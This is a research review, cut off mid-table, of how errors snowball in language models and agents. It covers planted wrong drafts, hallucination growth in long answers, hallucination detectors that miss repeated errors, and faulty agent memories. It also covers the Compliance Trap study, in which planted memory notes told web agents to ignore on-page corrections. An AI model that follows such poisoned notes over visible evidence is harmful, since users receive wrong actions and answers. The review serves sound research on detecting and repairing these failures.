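A worked solution gives a model a whole approach to follow, which a wrong total does not. The Game of 24 results support this explanation, as does the contrast between one inserted step, from which models usually recovered, and the long failed openings used by Kim and colleagues. But these experiments used different models and problems, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues compared bare answers with full drafts on the same task. The Gemma3 models did worse with faulty written reasoning in their history, but this doesn't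 settle the question because they are not reasoning models, and bare wrong totals also harmed non-reasoning models.

Difficulty probably matters as well. A thinking model can look up a number and add it almost without fail, so it loses little by starting again. But the drafts were for problems that good models sometimes got wrong, and the models with the highest competition scores lost the least. Still, difficulty can't explain everything, because the model that Kim and colleagues tested failed after a bad start even on problems it otherwise almost always solved. Six open models that solved 75% to 80% of Game of 24 puzzles unaided lost 20 to 43 points after one wrong draft.

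The tasks also differed in whether the model had to review its earlier work. A model keeping the running sum could ignore its earlier totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to read and judge the draft first. When Sinha and colleagues did ask the Qwen3 thinking models to recheck the previous total at every turn, the models improved very little and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

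However, the instruction to check does not explain Qwen3-32B's losses. Without it, the model scored 44% instead of 41% on AIME 2024, and 23% instead of 34% on the science questions. Even then, the prompt presented the draft as something to adopt or correct, so the model still had a reason to use it. Neither study tested a full wrong draft left in an earlier turn while the model worked on something else.

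The two findings are compatible if thinking protects a model mainly when it can work out the next step from reliable input and has little reason to consult its earlier text. This reading best fits the evidence, but it combines results from separate experiments. A direct test would give the same reasoning model the same problems while varying whether the context contained a wrong answer alone or with its full working, and whether the task required the model to use that material.

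An agent writing the history of the footbridge would be closer to the situation Cheng and colleagues studied. Even if its harness deleted the hidden thinking, the paragraphs it had to continue would still contain the wrong date and the invented repairs.

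## Snowballing in long answers, and what model size does to it

Experiments with planted errors can't show how much models' own errors snowball. To find out, researchers let a model write a long factual answer, split it into separate claims and check each one. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, by Kushal Chakrabarti, does this with eleven open models. The biggest models make fewer false claims than the smallest throughout a long answer, but the gap narrows along the way. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable because their hallucinations snowball faster, which is a stronger claim than the data suggest.

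### From the first claim to the last

The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-3 families, had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning. They wrote 64 biographies (from the FActScore benchmark), answers to 401 open-ended factual prompts (LongFact++), and descriptions of 48 things that came up in real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations). Claude extracted the claims and looked for evidence on each one by searching the web or, for the chatbot topics, a fixed collection of web pages. A claim without support counted as false.

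Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to each model's claims to estimate the error rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The error rate at the end follows from these two numbers:

end rate = start rate × (1 + relative rise).

In biographies, the smallest Qwen3 model starts at 97.0% and rises by 1.6%, so it ends at about 99%. The largest starts at 13.8% and rises by 229.6%, which takes it to about 45%. The same calculation for all six Qwen3 models gives these percentages of false claims:

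| Qwen3 model | Biographies: start | End | Open-ended prompts: start | End | Chatbot topics: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97 | 99 | 63 | 72 | 89 | 92 |
| 1.7B | 90 | 95 | 38 | 57 | 66 | 88 |
| 4B | 67 | 92 | 27 | 49 | 59 | 82 |
| 8B | 42 | 69 | 21 | 42 | 50 | 87 |
| 14B | 16 | 36 | 19 | 34 | 54 | 70 |
| 32B | 14 | 45 | 11 | 28 | 45 | 85 |

The relative rise makes the largest model look worst because it divides by a small starting error rate. A model that starts at 97% can't rise by more than about 3%. Chakrabarti reports that the rise grows up to 39-fold with size, from 5.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 229.6% in the largest. The models differ less when the rise is measured in odds, the number of false claims for each true one. Over a biography, the odds grow by a factor of 2.3 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 in the largest. On the open-ended prompts,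 the factor goes from 1.5 in the smallest model to 2.7 at 4 billion parameters, then stays between 2.2 and 3.1 in larger models.

The results on the chatbot topics come closest to supporting the paper's title. The largest model starts 44 percentage points ahead of the smallest and finishes only 7 points ahead, and the 14-billion-parameter model ends with fewer false claims than the 32-billion one. But this set of topics is the smallest, with one answer per topic.

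### Running out of facts

The error rate can rise with length even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. A person writing a long biography may start with the best-known facts and end up guessing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on GPT-4o. When the model wrote biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

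The amount of earlier text did not affect accuracy. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on the person's early life. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points when it wrote 400 words on one part of a life instead of 200 words on each of two parts.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for snowballing directly. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The remaining sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

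This is good evidence that one early slip does little damage in an ordinary biography. However, a model doesn't have to defend a wrong birthday, and few later facts depend on it, so the test is better evidence about whether errors spread than about whether models elaborate on them. The test also planted only one false sentence, and in the earlier test with apples, one or two wrong answers had little effect on GPT-3.5. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) concludes from edits to models' own earlier text that the accuracy of later statements depends on what came before.

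Running out of facts could also explain why the relative rise is larger in bigger models. A small model that has learned almost nothing about a politician is wrong from the first claim, so its error rate has little room to rise. A larger one may have learned a lot about her career and start guessing only when it reaches her childhood. Chakrabarti objects that error rates also rose on subjects with a Wikipedia page, significantly in 10 of the 11 models, but a model can run out of facts about a well-documented subject too.

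### After a false claim and after a true one

To look for a link between neighbouring claims, Chakrabarti calculated a relative risk:

relative risk = P(next claim false | this claim false) / P(next claim false | this claim true).

A value of 1 means that a claim is no more or less likely to be false when the one before it was false. Across all answers, the ratio ranged from 1.28 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 2.85 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Much of the clustering of false claims comes from subjects that the models didn't know at all, so Chakrabarti repeated the calculation using only mixed answers, which contain at least one true and one false claim.

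| Qwen3 model, mixed answers | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The ratio keeps rising with model size, but from 1.7 billion parameters upward the difference stays at about 20 points. Over that range, the ratio rises only because errors after a true claim become rarer. The chance that a false claim is followed by another falls from 80% to 50% as models grow, although Chakrabarti writes that fabrications become "increasingly self-perpetuating". In the two-rate model, both *a* and *b* fall, and the average run of false claims shortens from five to two.

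The steady rise in the ratio also depends partly on how the models choose tokens. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, where the models always chose the most probable token, the ratio peaked at 2.14 in the 4-billion-parameter model and was 1.79 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Even in mixed answers, false claims can cluster for reasons other than snowballing. A model's knowledge can be patchy within a subject, and if errors become more common toward the end of an answer for any reason, false claims will tend to appear near each other there. Claude's mistakes as the checker could also cluster, for instance if it confused two people with the same name. Chakrabarti did not have people recheck a sample of Claude's verdicts.

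Zhao and colleagues measured the same link in GPT-4o as a correlation. They found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart, and called it weak. In the two-rate model, the correlation between neighbours equals *b* − *a*, so 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points. At GPT-4o's overall error rate of about 9%, the chance of error would be roughly 8% after a correct fact and 18% after a wrong one. The relative risk would be above 2, higher than in any of the Qwen3 models' mixed answers. The two studies therefore disagree more about how to describe the link than about its size. In percentage points, the rise in error rate after a wrong fact is about half as large in GPT-4o as in Qwen3-8B.

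If the user decides which facts an answer must cover, the model can't put the ones it is most likely to get wrong last. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters by asking for five specific facts in a single prompt. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. The chance of a correct answer also dropped from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row.

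This looks more like snowballing, but the streaks have the same problem as the relative risk across all answers. Half of the 600 subjects came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, so a run of errors often just means the subject is obscure. The model that wrote the questions may also have put the easier ones first.

### Confidence after a fabrication

Chakrabarti attributes snowballing to the way a model's uncertainty fades after it has made something up. To measure what the model fails to notice, the study compares its probabilities for the next token with those of a stronger model, called the *oracle*. This is usually a larger model from the same family. For each possible token *x*, the disagreement is the log-ratio

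δ(*x*) = log *p*ₘ(*x*) − log *p*ₒ(*x*),

where *p*ₘ is the model's probability and *p*ₒ the oracle's. A positive δ means that the model rates the token more highly than the oracle does. The mean of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the average gap between the two (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). The variance measures how much the gap depends on which token the model happens to draw. The average squared disagreement is the sum of two parts:

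E[δ²] = KL² + Var[δ].

Suppose a model is about to write the year the footbridge closed and assigns 2016 and 2018 a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for 2016 and 1.61 for 2018, with a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 1.21. The squared mean is only 0.26, so the variance accounts for most of the disagreement. Drawing 2016 does no harm, but drawing 2018 is a mistake that the oracle would probably have avoided, and everything the model writes afterward has to build on it.

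The model's own uncertainty is the *entropy* of its probabilities, −Σ *p*ₘ(*x*) log *p*ₘ(*x*), and doesn't involve the oracle. In four Qwen3 models, entropy jumped at the first token of the first false claim, then lost half of that increase in less than one token. The mean gap took about three tokens to lose half of its increase, and the standard deviation of δ took three to five.

Entropy falls rapidly because a comma or the word "after" is about as easy to predict following "closed in 2018" as it would be following the correct date.

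The oracle-based measures fade more slowly, but it is less clear that this links one false claim to the next. Answers in the study contained about one claim per 30 to 40 tokens, so most of the increase would be gone before the next claim began. The standard deviation settled at most 9% above its earlier level, but entropy stayed 11% to 45% above its own, so some of the model's uncertainty remained.

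Chakrabarti also reports that the variance's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49% between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. This is expected as a model approaches its oracle, because when two sets of probabilities are similar, the mean gap is roughly half the variance, so its square shrinks much faster than the variance. Both the variance and the squared mean gap became smaller.

The oracle can also be wrong. Only 65% of the claims in biographies written by Qwen3-32B, one of the oracles, were supported. The contrast between entropy and the other two measures still held when the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, which is from a different model family. The error rates and relative risks depend only on Claude's checks, not on an oracle.

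### Narrowing the variance

To test whether the variance causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model as it wrote. The software stepped in when the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated. For two tokens at a time, it replaced the model's probabilities with

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*ₘ(*x*) exp[−λ(δ(*x*) − μ)² + νδ(*x*)],

where μ is the mean gap. The first term in the exponent makes a token less likely the further its δ lies from the mean, and λ controls the strength of this effect. The software sets ν to keep the mean gap at μ, so only the variance changes.

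Halving the variance reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models from the three families. In Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. The answers stayed about as long and made about as many claims. Settings meant to increase the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the interruption alone can't explain the improvement.

These figures are for the timing that turned out best for each model, and four of the six models contributed only 20 to 23 answers each. Chakrabarti describes the figures as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve. Someone with a better model available at every token could have that model write the answer instead.

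The test does not isolate snowballing, though, because it never compares what a model writes after a false claim with what it writes after a corrected one. The software adjusted an average of 16 to 48 tokens per answer, wherever the two models' outputs differed enough, so it could have prevented false claims whether or not they resulted from earlier ones.

In a second version, the software intervened only between two consecutive false claims. The second claim was then true in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and setting. This version looks closer to a test of snowballing, but Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was false, so almost any disturbance would have made some of those claims true. In mixed answers without the intervention, Qwen3-8B follows a false claim with a true one half of the time. With the intervention, it did so in 33% to 39% of the selected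 cases. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40% without the intervention and 50% to 52% with it. A fair comparison would have redrawn the same tokens without narrowing the variance.

### What a disagreement detector misses

The resampling detector that responded less to follow-on false claims was *semantic entropy*. It groups a model's answers to the same question by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, so a high value suggests that the model is guessing. For each false claim, Chakrabarti sorted 25 answers to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score is zero if all 25 fall into one group and about 0.69 if they split almost evenly between two.

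In four Qwen3 models, the first false claim in a run had an average disagreement score of 0.26 to 0.37. False claims that directly followed another one averaged 0.17 to 0.26 and were nearly four times as common. A detector that relies on disagreement would therefore respond more weakly to these later false claims.

Chakrabarti concludes that the model cannot detect this failure. But the 25 comparison answers each start again from the prompt. If one history of the footbridge invents some repairs, the others probably won't mention them, and so won't support or contradict the claim. The score would then be zero even if the model had been very uncertain about the repairs while writing about them.

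Detectors of this kind also fail when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied short questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that confidently repeated errors are harder to detect, and that the prompts that trigger them differ between models.

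Signs of these errors remain inside the model. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity, and the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where they scored 0.87 at picking out invented names and other entities, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. It is therefore too strong to call the errors invisible to the model itself, although the output probabilities alone may not reveal them.

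### Size in the other studies

Larger models generally know more, but they make some kinds of error almost as often as smaller ones. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples declined sharply, while the number of errors repeated in every sample stayed level or rose slightly. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues saw only modest gains from size, but they tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

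The results are also mixed once an error is in the context. On the running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that size helped models cope with a long history but did not protect them from planted mistakes. *Contextual Drag* allows 24 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, across three families and eight tasks. After one wrong draft, the larger model was more accurate in all 24, but it lost fewer points than the smaller one in only 15. The larger GPT-OSS model lost less on every task, while the larger Nemotron did so on only two of eight. (The three models that Zhang and colleagues tested differ in too many ways to serve as a comparison of sizes.)

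Larger models have a clearer advantage when agents retry failed steps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that, within a model family, larger agents are less likely to repeat a tool call that has just failed. The larger models copied less from their context, but they were no better at using the error message. A fitted line suggests that the tendency to repeat failed calls would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion.

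The influence of earlier answers may also be harder to remove in very large models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn and measured how that word shifted the model's answer to a different question. In the smallest chat models tested, ten attention heads (small components that draw information from earlier text) accounted for all the link between the two answers. At 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%, so the rest must come from elsewhere in the network.

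Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Chakrabarti's measurements. The main relative risks cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the position curves only those with up to 32 billion. None of the models could reason at length or look anything up. It is unknown how the leading models of 2026 behave under the same test, especially when they can search for a fact instead of guessing it.

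## How a wrong note enters an agent's memory and what it does there

An agent's notes can outlast the evidence against them, so a wrong one may mislead the agent for a long time.

### An agent that looked for an item that did not exist

In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes mistakes the agent made. The agent's software replaced the record of its actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the existing summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations.

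At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent decided several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases of this kind. False statements about the game got into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries, and often took a very long time to undo. Meanwhile, the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case it planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move. The Gemini instance that checked for hallucinations was not a reliable safeguard, since Google attributes some of the agent's fixations to it.

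The case shows that false beliefs can persist in an agent's notes even when nobody planted them. It doesn't show how common this is or how much the notes contributed. The model had probably learned about the Tea in training, so the agent might have looked for the item again even if someone had deleted every mention of it. Context length is another possible cause, because the agent tended to repeat old actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. To isolate the effect of the notes, Zhang would have had to restart the agent from the same point with correct ones.

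Before a second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act as a player who was new to the game, and it avoided several hallucinations based on other Pokémon games. This suggests that training data was an important source of the errors, although the second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness. The agent completed the game both times, in 813 hours and 406.5 hours, so none of its false beliefs stopped it permanently.

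### How plans become facts

The Tea began as a mix-up between two games, but a note can also be wrong when everything the agent has read is correct. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that automatic systems had written about long conversations. In one conversation, a woman named Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. In the note, she is already building the academy, and her network supports that project. Each part of the note has some basis in the conversation, so the error is hard to spot.

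Liu and Zhao compared each note with the passages that the system had cited for it, and then with a wider selection of earlier passages. The cited passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the notes in one dataset and 51% in the other. The wider selection supported about 60% of these, so most of them were only badly referenced. The remaining notes, 17% of all notes in the first dataset and 21% in the second, were still unsupported. The search may have missed some evidence, and models made most of the judgements, although human reviewers agreed with them on 96% of a sample.

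Agents also merge and rewrite their notes, and qualifications are easily lost when they do. Liu and Zhao counted how often a note changed the time of an event or whether it was planned, uncertain or real. When the model Gemma wrote the notes, 8.4% of the first versions had the timing wrong and 15.8% had the certainty wrong. By the fourth round of rewriting, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. With Qwen, both rates rose to more than 90%, from 7% and 12%. Rewriting may not account for all the increase, because the set of notes and the settings of the writing models also changed between rounds.

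Hedges are probably easy to lose because a phrase such as "hopes to" looks unnecessary in a short summary. Suppose the council's minutes mention a plan to repaint the footbridge in spring, and the agent's note reads "footbridge repainted in spring". Once the minutes have left the context, nothing in the note shows that the repainting was only planned.

An agent can also turn a single event into a general rule. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a user whose friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. If the agent saves this as "ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and leaves out a warning about asthma, it may later recommend the drug to someone who should avoid it.

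Ha and colleagues also traced real failures on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. When the system answered a question that the conversation gave no answer to, the error began in note-writing 97.7% of the time. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began in retrieval, where the system failed to find the right note or ranked it too low. Bad notes therefore do the most damage on questions where the agent should say that it doesn't know.

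Errors in writing and updating memory caused a minority of failures in at least one system. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. The assistant failed on 467 of 1,711 questions, and the researchers traced 394 of these failures by replacing the output of one stage at a time with a correct version. Writing accounted for 18% of the traced failures, updating for 10% and retrieval for 34%. In the remaining 38%, the assistant had the information it needed and still answered wrongly.

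### Lessons that recommend the mistake

Besides facts, some agents save lessons about how to do a task. A lesson from a failure can be useful, but only if the agent understood what went wrong. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, describe an agent that tries to pay for a change to a flight reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

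Zhu and colleagues call this the *self-confirmation trap*. An agent makes a mistake while carrying out a task, then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies the same mistake. The term excludes accurate records of the failure and new errors that the agent introduces while writing the lesson. The travel-certificate lesson is also elaboration, because its false explanation about the order of the steps protects the original error.

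To find out how common such lessons are, three people compared stored lessons with the records of the tasks behind them, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The tasks came from a simulated retail service desk, and each had at least one failed attempt. When an agent reflected on a single attempt and saved its conclusions directly, 22% of the lessons were traps. The share was 16% with a method that also used the model's own judgement of whether the attempt had succeeded, and 11% when the model compared four attempts. It was 5% in a system where other models reviewed the lessons before storage. The rates would probably be lower if the sample had included tasks without failures. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons behind each percentage.

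They then tested the traps' effect on new retail tasks for which the agent's ordinary search brought up a confirmed trap. They ran these tasks with the lesson unchanged, removed or corrected, and kept everything else the agent retrieved the same. With 60 runs per condition, the original mistake recurred in 50% of runs with the bad lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the corrected one. The agent succeeded in 40%, 55% and 65% of runs, respectively.

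This is unusually direct evidence of snowballing from agents' own errors, because it compares the same context with and without the error. But the agent made the same mistake in 30% of runs without any lesson about it, so more than half of the recurrences with the bad lesson would probably have happened anyway. That may also be why correcting the lesson helped more than deleting it, since the corrected version warned the agent about a mistake it already tended to make.

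### Wrong notes and missing notes

Deleting a doubtful note is a good idea only if a missing note does less harm than a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues compared the two by editing the memory of their assistant. They chose questions that it had answered correctly, then either removed the relevant fact from its notes or replaced it with a plausible false one. As a control, they reordered the sentences of the same notes without changing any facts, because even a harmless edit can alter a model's later output. The assistant then continued through the rest of the conversation, updating its memory as usual, before it answered the questions again.

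In a simpler test, Liu and Zhao gave three models the same context with a correct note, a distorted note or no note, and asked a question that depended on the note. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate in each study rose above the rate with a correct note.

| Study | Source of the error | Wrong note | Missing note or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The agents themselves | 25 | 10 |
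| Jiang and colleagues | Planted | 43 | 25 |
| Liu and Zhao | Planted | 84 to 93 | 93 to 99.5 |

The differences probably depend mostly on what other information the agent could use. Liu and Zhao asked for information that was in the note, so a model without it had little chance of answering. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a false fact raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record contained the right one, but by only 10 points when other notes or saved images supported the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues' agents could consult the service desk's rules.

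A wrong note did more harm than a missing one where other evidence was sometimes available. An agent has a reason to look elsewhere when it finds nothing in its notes, but not when it finds a clear but false statement. After a missing note, an agent may also admit that it doesn't know, whereas a wrong note usually leads to a false answer. When Liu and Zhao let two models retrieve notes in the ordinary way, an invalid note led to misinformation in 96% of cases with one model and 100% with the other.

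Of the wrong answers that followed a planted falsehood, 97% quoted the altered note as evidence. This made them look well supported, although a citation to the agent's own notes shows only that the answer agrees with them. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the planted falsehoods were still in memory. When Jiang and colleagues had the assistant check its own work, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. When they told it that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the final answering step, because the note appeared to support the answer.

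Jiang and colleagues could be fairly sure that the planted errors had caused the failures. In each of 267 wrong cases, across all types of planted error, they restored only the altered fact and asked again. This corrected 209 of the answers. Another 55 were chance variations or also occurred with the control edit, and the remaining three stayed wrong with neither explanation. But the researchers kept only edits that led to a wrong answer or no answer when the altered notes were read alone, so the results apply only to errors that could do harm.

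In these tests, the model often reasoned soundly from a false premise. Because the questions were about the altered fact itself, they measured whether the error persisted but showed little about how it spreads.

### Notes that conflict with what the agent can see

A wrong note may be less dangerous if the agent can see the true state for itself. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested this with agents that use websites. For each task, they wrote short pieces of advice, some helpful and some plausible but wrong, and presented them to the agent as memories of past experience. The wrong advice referred to real buttons and links on the site, so an agent could follow it without a technical error.

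On 77 tasks from the benchmark WebArena, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. These tasks may exaggerate the effect because they came from a set whose outcomes were already known to be sensitive to such notes. Chen and colleagues therefore built 231 new tasks and finalized all the notes before testing any model. The table shows the percentage of these new tasks that each model completed when a note was visible at every step.

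| Model | No note | Helpful note | Wrong note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 |

Notes about a different task on the same site changed the results by less than three points, so the extra text itself did not cause the losses. The models lost between 79% and 94% of the tasks that they could otherwise complete, and the strongest model lost the smallest share. Chen and colleagues emphasise that stronger models lose more, which is true in percentage points because those models otherwise complete more tasks.

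One group of tasks tested whether agents would follow an explicit correction on the page when the wrong note in their memory included an instruction to ignore it. Without a note, Qwen3.5-27B completed 25% of these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 23% and Gemma 4%. With the wrong note, none of the three completed any. An agent can therefore have the right information in its context and still follow its memory, although these agents were instructed to do so.

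Agents that had followed wrong advice seldom got back on course. In the WebArena tasks, two Qwen models returned to the path they had taken without a note in 7% to 15% of the runs where wrong advice had diverted them, compared with 27% to 42% after helpful advice. Part of this gap may arise because a helpful note often leads toward the same page that an unaided agent would eventually reach.

In three models, the damage differed by no more than half a percentage point between notes placed in the developer's instructions and notes placed at the bottom of each web page. This suggests that the models responded more to the content of the notes than to the authority of their location. However, the researchers and another model had written the notes as clear instructions to do one thing and avoid another. An agent's own notes may be vaguer and so less likely to mislead it.

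A note can mislead an agent even when everything in it is true. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "false memory" for experience that was valid where the agent gained it but doesn't fit a new situation. In one case, the stored mathematics problems had paired the word "younger" with addition, and the model added again in a new problem that required subtraction. Storing more examples with the same misleading pattern made such errors more frequent.

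Tran and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model notes designed to mislead it on tasks that included judging film reviews. The model's confidence in an answer was a weak guide to whether the notes had misled it, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.68. A measure based on the model's internal activity scored 0.76 to 0.97. The examples were constructed and the model was small, but the results agree with the earlier finding that probes can detect some repeated errors that a model's answers don't reveal.

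### Correcting the memory and correcting the conversation

An agent's mistake in a conversation can survive because the agent saves it in memory or because the user accepts it and asks a follow-up question based on it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, in which a larger model played the user. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's answer with either a correct statement or a false one that was otherwise nearly identical.

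The researchers then ran four versions of each conversation. They gave the false statement to the system that updates the memory in one version, to the simulated user in another, to both in the third and to neither in the fourth. Each conversation then continued without further interference, so any later difference between versions must come from the planted error and the route it took, or from chance variation in the user's questions.

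In two models with 7 billion parameters, the error soon faded from ordinary answers. When it had entered by both routes, it raised the share of answers containing the falsehood by 58 percentage points in one model and 64 in the other at the next turn, but by only 4 and 7 points twelve turns later. The effect shrank partly because the conversation moved on to other subjects. When Xiao and colleagues asked directly about the altered fact, the models gave the false answer more often and for longer. An agent can therefore appear to have dropped an error that is still in its memory.

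The memory route generally had the stronger and longer-lasting effect. To confirm this, the researchers planted the error in one of the models, waited three turns, and then repaired the conversation, the memory or both. They asked the model a direct question and measured how much more often it gave the false answer than in the version with no error.

| Repair | Remaining increase in false answers | Reduction |
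|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Wrong memory by itself caused 12.9 points of the increase and a wrong conversation by itself caused 5.3. Together these come to about the full 17.8, so the two effects hardly overlapped in this test. If a user corrects an agent in the chat but the old note remains, most of the error's influence may remain too. Deleting only the note works better, but the earlier turns can still reintroduce the error.

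How long an error lasts also depends on the design of the memory. The main system rewrote a single running summary after every turn, and the planted error gradually disappeared from it. A second system saved each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. The wrong entry stayed in that memory, and its effect remained high over the 12 turns. Rewriting can remove an old error, but Liu and Zhao found that it also damages true notes. Keeping the original entries avoids that damage but also preserves mistakes.

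All the errors in this experiment were planted, and Xiao and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the false statement had entered the memory, about five in six. The results therefore show what happens after a wrong note is written, not how often an agent would write one. An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to repair than these planted ones. The model had no particular reason to make the planted error itself, so it had little reason to repeat it once the researchers had restored the memory and the conversation. The agent that was trying to get the Tea, by contrast, could have made the same mistake again without any notes.

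## What happens when an agent keeps rereading what it wrote

Tests of wrong notes usually count the wrong answers that one false statement causes. In ordinary use, an agent may also save those answers, retrieve them later and save further answers based on them. After enough rounds, most of the agent's evidence on a question may be its own earlier output.

### A store that only grows

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this loop in a very simple form. Each run concerned one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. The memory store started with ten records of the figure, some true and the rest with one digit changed. In each of 150 cycles, the software drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and saved the answer as a new record. Nothing in the prompt suggested that any record might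 be wrong, and no outside evidence entered the store.

The software also never deleted anything, which limits how bad the store can get. If nine of the first ten records are false and the model then gives 150 false answers, 159 of the 160 records (99.4%) are false. The one true record is still there, but the agent seldom draws it.

A model can therefore score low on such a store even when the store still contains the right answer. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked each of four models the same question eight times, with a new random draw each time. A single answer was right 13% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, but at least one of the eight answers was right for 63% to 75% of the facts.

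### The copy function and the tipping point

The model affects this loop through its response to a mixture of true and false records. Chen and colleagues describe that response with a *copy function*, γ(φ), the probability that the model writes a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved records is false. They estimate the function by counting how often the model wrote a falsehood after retrieving each number of false records from zero to eight, rather than by fitting it to the results.

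Suppose that a store has *n* records and a share *f* of them is false. Let *g*(*f*) be the average of the copy function over all the samples that the agent might draw. On average, the next answer changes the false share by

(*g*(*f*) − *f*) / (*n* + 1).

The share of false entries in the store rises if the agent's new entries are false more often than the existing ones, and falls if they are false less often.

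A hypothetical copy function shows how the same agent can end up at either extreme. Suppose the copy rate, the agent's chance of writing a falsehood, is 0% when none of the retrieved records are false, 5% when a quarter are, 50% when half are, 95% when three quarters are, and 100% when all are, changing linearly between these points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each retrieved sample has the same share of false records as the whole store, and that the copy rate changes only when the store has doubled in size.

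One store starts with 3 false records out of 12, or 25%. The agent's next 12 answers add 0.6 false records on average, which lowers the false share to 3.6 of 24, or 15%. At that share the copy rate is 3%, so the next 24 answers add 0.72 false records and the share falls to 4.32 of 48, or 9%. Another store starts with 9 false records out of 12, or 75%. The next 12 answers add 11.4 false records, which raises the share to 20.4 of 24, or 85%.

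| Records in the store | False share, starting from 3 of 12 | False share, starting from 9 of 12 |
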